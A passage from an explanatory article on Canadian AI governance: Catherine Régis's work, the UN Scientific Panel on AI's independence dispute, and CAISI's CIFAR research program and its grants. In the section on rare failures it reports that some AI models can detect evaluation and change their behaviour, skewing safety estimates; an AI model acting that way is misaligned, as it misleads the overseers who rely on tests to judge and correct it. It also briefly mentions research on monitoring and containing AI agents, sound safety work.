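Régis told the committee that another reason to pass AIDA was that Canada needed clear standards at home to be credible in international talks on AI. She acknowledged that the country has less influence than the United States or China, but thought its research and its part in creating the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) gave it some.

GPAI had no power to make law, so its influence came through experts and shared ideas. The ministry credited talks at GPAI, the OECD and the G7 with bringing countries closer to agreement on key definitions. It also rewrote AIDA's definition of an AI system to match the OECD's more closely. The ministry did not say what the Responsible AI group, which Régis co-chaired, had contributed.

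Régis also co-edited *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a 2023 book from Mila and UNESCO. According to Mila (2023), its 18 articles cover subjects such as AI's effects on Indigenous and LGBTI communities, the place of global South countries in AI governance, and autonomous weapons.

More recently she has studied the UN Scientific Panel, in a 2025 policy paper for Mila and in a workshop talk that IVADO summarized. The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its annual reports are supposed to be "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a safeguard works poorly but cannot tell them to replace it.

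Régis spoke before the UN had chosen the panel's members. She wanted to know whether scientific evidence could influence governments that did not want to regulate, which by then included Canada. She thought the panel held considerable promise but regretted that its mandate excluded military AI. Drawing on the precedents of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International AI Safety Report, she warned that speed can reduce both scientific rigour and broad participation. She also listed questions that the resolution had left open: how the UN would judge expertise, and how the panel would handle conflicts of interest, consult companies and civil society, and deal with politicians.

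The UN has since answered the question about expertise most fully. According to its *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, weighing expertise, discipline, gender and region, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio's election fits Régis's point about research better than her argument about credibility, which is harder to reconcile with a Canadian becoming co-chair a year after Canada's AI bill died.

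### The dispute over the panel's independence

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. According to Mila's summary, one of the report's central findings is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel said the evidence on AI's macroeconomic and environmental effects was still too uneven for firm conclusions. It made no policy recommendations, to avoid becoming politicized.

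This is very fast for a scientific body. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment, partly because its drafts go through extensive review. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some link to the panel. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments passed a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

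Almost everyone at the talks wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States, according to Oweke. Members must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no individual declarations in the panel's report. The report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they want itemized declarations and a standing committee that can make members step aside from subjects in which they have an interest.

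This complaint is persuasive and concerns one of the questions Régis had raised. A declaration that only the UN can read does little to reassure outsiders. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and not slow the reports down.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the report concentrates on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, gives less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and undervalues existing laws. They suspect this focus reflects the interests of prominent members. The objection to the report's focus is harder to judge. The most capable systems are changing fastest, which is a good reason for an annual report to put them first. But Régis's work is mostly about harms like those caused by a biased hiring program, which Tucker and colleagues think the report covers too thinly. They ask the panel to explain how it ranks its subjects and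 to show where members disagree, since the report says only that no member endorses every point.

The UN's own role is similarly disputed. The UN says that its staff do not direct the panel's scientific work and that it neither reviews nor approves the findings. But its digital technologies office coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the secretariat and the scientists, and pooled funding so that no country's money pays for a particular report. The panel cannot make either change alone, because both depend on the UN secretariat and the member states.

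## How the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program works

Régis had been co-directing the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) for about a month when AIDA lapsed in January 2025. The program pays academics to study AI's dangers. Unlike AIDA, it would not bind companies, so it depends on them and on governments to use the findings.

### The money and the two streams

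François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched CAISI in Montréal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives its initial budget as $50 million over five years. CAISI belongs to the innovation ministry, which was also responsible for AIDA. It does research in two ways. CIFAR funds investigator-led projects, in which researchers propose their own questions. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity.

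CIFAR's share is $27 million for the period from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, according to the federal record of the agreement in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, reported that, in addition to funding research grants, the money would help Mila and its two sister institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, hire staff scientists who work on safety.

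The government's own stream had started 13 projects by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). They cover deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CAISI also tests models jointly with institutes in other countries and has contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Régis and Papernot do not run any of this work.

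### What the co-directors decide

In February 2025 CIFAR named nine people to sit with the two co-directors on a research council. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists several computer scientists, managers from the three institutes, a National Research Council executive and a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology. Régis is the only member whose listed research is mainly about law and regulation, although Papernot has a post in Toronto's law faculty as well as in engineering and computer science.

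The co-directors chair the council and provide scientific leadership. According to Brooks, CIFAR said when it appointed Régis and Papernot that the council would meet monthly to set priorities and make funding decisions, but CIFAR has also said that the council advises it. Neither description gives the co-directors a veto or their own budget. CIFAR is presumably accountable for the money in either case, since it signed the agreement with the ministry.

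Some council members also benefit from the program. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto joined the council in February 2025 and won one of the program's first grants in June. Mathias Lécuyer of the University of British Columbia, another member, belongs to a research network the program funds. Canada has few AI safety researchers, so it would be hard to fill a council with experts who never apply for grants. But CIFAR has not explained in its announcements how the council dealt with these cases, such as whether McIlraith left the room. Régis raised the same question about conflicts of interest on the UN Scientific Panel, and publishing a short rule would resolve it here.

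### From an international report to a call for proposals

The program had its first research agenda before it had directors. At the launch, CIFAR said the "initial roadmap" would be the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). Only an interim version of that report existed then. The full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, and CIFAR opened its first call for proposals the next day.

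Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*, describes a 298-page review of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that people can use for many tasks), with input from 96 researchers and officials. The review makes no specific policy recommendations, but it identifies what experts don't know. For example, developers cannot really explain why their models behave as they do, and nobody has good ways to measure and monitor the risks. Papernot said the program would try to answer some of these questions.

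The first call was for work on identifying AI-generated content, on privacy in areas such as health care, and on what happens when developers train models on text and images that other models produced. At the February 2025 webinar that Lowey covered, Papernot explained that a model that learns repeatedly from such synthetic data may fail to learn how varied the real world is, or become unstable when someone attacks it.

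The co-directors had a small budget and had to choose which risks to prioritize. They excluded AI's environmental effects, including its energy use, to save money for safety. They also decided to leave the threat to humanity's survival for later, though that decision was never very firm. The first grants included a project by Bengio on a monitoring system for AI agents and one by Gillian Hadfield on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. By January 2026, CIFAR listed the loss of human control among the program's concerns.

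### Grants, networks and the alignment call

CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026.

| Type of funding | Announced | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, first round | June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 each for one year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 each over two years |
| Alignment research | February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second |
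| Catalyst Projects, second round | March 2026 | 8 | More than $1 million in total |

Catalyst Grants are for new and uncertain ideas. CIFAR planned to fund up to six in the first round but chose ten. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reports that each grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, which fits the aim of training a new generation of specialists. All ten teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supported. In the second round, only two of the eight teams included one.

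Solution Networks are larger teams that must build something people can use. The original offer was up to $700,000 over two or three years, and the first two networks each received the full amount over two years.

The alignment money went through the Alignment Project, a British fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) announced the call on 5 August 2025, with a deadline of 10 September. The fund then had more than £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. CAISI promised up to $1 million, through CIFAR, for Canadian research. The fund has since grown, and the UK institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

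Canada's four winners also get computing resources and expert support, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Funding all four for a second year at the same rate would bring the total cost to $1.32 million. At least one project will have to stop after a year unless CIFAR adds money or cuts the rate.

Nearly a third of the way through the agreement's term, CIFAR had announced 24 awards totalling a little over $4 million, about 15% of its $27 million. The staff scientists account for some of the gap. Starting slowly leaves money to study dangers nobody had identified in 2025, but it means most of the research the program could fund has yet to begin.

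### Fake evidence in court

The first Solution Network is studying whether courts can protect themselves from AI-generated material, including forged photographs and videos, and legal documents in which a chatbot has invented facts or cases. Ebrahim Bagheri, of the University of Toronto, and Maura Grossman, of the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School, lead the team. People could always forge evidence, but Bagheri points out that they can now do it quickly and on a large scale. Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* reports Grossman's argument that courts still rely on human intuition from an analogue era.

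The team plans a free, open-source tool for judges, clerks and people who represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer. The researchers will design and test it with people who work in the courts. Grossman wants it to detect when its results are uncertain, and CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* says it should support human judgment without replacing it. The team said in Brooks (2025), *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, that even a tool that got 50, 60 or 70 percent of the way would help courts a great deal.

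That depends on what a judge does with the result. Suppose parties submit 1,000 videos to family courts and 20 are fake. A tool that catches 70% of the fakes will flag 14 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 genuine videos, it will flag 49 of those, so more than three-quarters of the flagged videos will be real. A mother with a genuine recording of a threat might have to pay an expert to defend it, while the six fakes that the tool missed could look more trustworthy than before. Courts would need rules on what a flag means and who pays for a further check. Better software can't provide those rules, so there is good reason to have legal scholars on the team.

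The network's two years end in late 2027.

### Nigerian Pidgin and biased filters

The second network studies how language models process Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak, mainly in West Africa. Models trained on standard English often misclassify it as offensive. A social media company that moderates posts with such a model may delete harmless messages or punish the people who wrote them.

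Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the work with colleagues in Canada and Nigeria. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, pays part of the cost. The team plans to create the first benchmarks, or standard tests, for bias and safety in Pidgin. A network of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and the models.

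In a simple test of this kind, researchers might write each of 1,000 harmless messages in both standard English and Pidgin. If a filter blocks 20 of the standard versions and 120 of the Pidgin ones, the meaning of the messages can't explain the difference. Developers could use the test to correct the filter, and regulators could use it to question companies that haven't done so. The team will publish its tools openly, but companies aren't required to use them.

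Ogbuokiri also expects the work to help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who use other varieties of English.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has one of the four alignment grants. Jiang's project is about how to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to find, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions after an unusual request.

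Suppose testers send a model 10,000 ordinary requests and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model answers ten million requests a day, it could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

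Jiang proposes to use established statistical tools for rare events, which researchers have seldom applied to language models. One common tool is importance sampling, in which testers oversample dangerous cases and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to trick the model, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of these attempts and never on other requests. Testers would probably see no failures among 100,000 requests drawn from normal use. They would see about 100 among 100,000 attempted tricks, and multiplying that rate by the share of tricks in normal use gives the overall failure rate of one in a million.

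The method works only if testers know which requests are dangerous. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use, which is no longer safe to assume. Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* says that, according to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, some models can now tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. An estimate from such a model could be far too low.

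### What the program has produced so far

CIFAR's review of the first year, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), lists more activity than findings. It reports 12 projects, $2.4 million and more than 55 experts. It also mentions a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models and a Mila studio working on the dangers of companion chatbots. Neither is among the 12 awards, so the program may have supported them through its funding for the institutes. CIPHER, one of the first Catalyst projects, combines AI with human experts to detect foreign disinformation, and the team intends to offer it to civil society groups around the world.

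Even when results appear, it will be hard to tell how much the program contributed. For example, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using a $165,000 alignment grant to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave, using game theory. Jin's lab, the Jinesis AI Lab, has received $8 million in grants from many funders since 2025, and the alignment grant is about 2% of that amount.

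Neither CIFAR's review nor Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a June briefing on AI policy, credits the program with changing a law or policy. The closest thing to practical influence is advice from CAISI's broader work, published in late 2026, on keeping AI agents from causing harm beyond their tasks. The University of Toronto's announcement, *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, describes the advice but does not tie it to a CIFAR grant.

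### Régis's reasons and her influence

Régis has mostly defended the program as a service to policymakers. "We really need to have solid research to guide policy," she told Hemmadi in January 2025. When CIFAR appointed her, she said CAISI should give the government and the public a deeper understanding of AI's risks and practical tools to address them. She also wants to train young researchers and contribute to work abroad. In iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, she said much about AI safety remained unknown and Canadian researchers should help define the field and stay "two steps ahead" of possible harm.

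The program has expanded its work on law and society, which may reflect Régis's influence. Most of the first ten grants went to technical projects, such as those on attacks on language models and safe robotic chemistry laboratories. The courts network brought in legal scholars five months later. Then, in March 2026, CIFAR devoted a whole round to the social sciences and humanities, as Davidson (2026) describes in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

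Several of those eight projects are close to subjects Régis has worked on. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey voters several times to see whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change their political attitudes more than a single conversation does. Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, is studying whether empathetic language from a chatbot makes people trust medical advice they should question. Another team is designing a system in which Indigenous communities oversee AI, based on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace and ideas about managing shared resources.

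But CIFAR does not attribute the theme to her, and it had promised this kind of research before she arrived. Hemmadi reported on the day of the launch, a month before her appointment, that the money would pay for projects in both computer science and social science. Régis argued publicly for interdisciplinary research, co-chaired the council that helped choose the projects, and endorsed the first grants in a joint statement with Papernot. This is good evidence that she supported the direction, but CIFAR has not published enough to show whether the council would have chosen differently without her.

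### Findings that nobody has to act on

CAISI has no regulatory authority. Gauthier Gidel of Université de Montréal, for example, has a Catalyst Grant to automate the search for weaknesses in language models. If he finds a serious one, he can warn the developer and publish his method, but CAISI cannot order the developer to fix it. No general federal AI law requires a fix either, because AIDA never passed. Developers also choose whether to give CAISI access to their systems. CAISI has signed a cooperation agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere, but Hemmadi noted in 2024 that Britain's institute had struggled to get access to models even after eight large developers had agreed to pre-release testing.

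Régis and Papernot treat research as a complement to law. She wants it to guide policy, and he told the webinar that training more experts would give regulators more people to consult. Papernot also suggested that cryptography could shift the cost of checking a system from the public to its developer. In principle, a company could prove that its model has a certain property without handing the model over. The company would still need a reason to provide the proof, such as a legal requirement or a demand from a large customer like a government. The new federal strategy includes plans for a "Trusted AI" certification program that appears to be voluntary, and one of the March projects is studying how to certify AI for particular professional roles, so the research may first become useful in certification.

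The program's position in government is awkward for Régis, who told MPs that an AI commissioner should not sit inside a ministry that also funds AI, as CAISI does. CIFAR's management of the program puts some distance between the minister and the choice of grants, but the ministry still pays for them and will decide whether to continue after March 2029.

The program will also have to decide what counts as success. The funding agreement lists new knowledge, cooperation between institutions, trained staff and useful material for policymakers as expected results. The program could achieve all of these without making any AI system safer. A better test of each finished project would be whether a developer, court or regulator had used its results.

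### Slow research and the turn towards adoption

Researchers who applied for the first Catalyst Grants in February 2025 heard the results in June and had funding until about June 2026. A developer can replace its model more than once in those 16 months, which matters most for studies of a particular model's faults. A statistical method or a set of Pidgin test messages should remain useful on later models, and an automated attack can be rerun on them, so the program would do well to favour such work.

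The program's small budget is a harder problem. Lowey pointed out that Amazon alone expected to invest about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, most of it in AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the equivalent of the program's entire budget in about two hours. Régis called the gap "certainly a challenge" and saw no easy solution, but said the gap would keep growing without independent public research. Papernot added that Ottawa's $2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat".

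By then, governments had begun to talk less about safety and more about getting people to use AI. Régis told The Canadian Press in June 2025 that this worried her, but she thought Canada could use its strength in research as soft power. Papernot responded that safety is a prerequisite for adoption.

Ottawa's later decisions support AI safety as well as adoption. Its June 2026 strategy promised CAISI another $50 million, matching its original budget, and $130 million for turning AI research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The CAISI money is for tracking new risks, technical research and evaluating the transparency of models. The ministry has not said how much CIFAR will get. In October, Canada and Britain agreed to share more information on the most advanced AI and to explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet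 Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November, Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Canada had signed the declaration along with other countries and developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

The largest new commitment went to LawZero rather than the research program. Yoon (2026) reported in September, in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, that Ottawa would invest $150 million in the Montréal non-profit, where Bengio is scientific director and which is trying to build a new kind of AI model. That is more than five times CIFAR's budget for the research program. If LawZero succeeds, it could do more for safety than dozens of small grants. But the money supports a single technical approach, which won't resolve questions such as how judges should handle suspicious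 videos.
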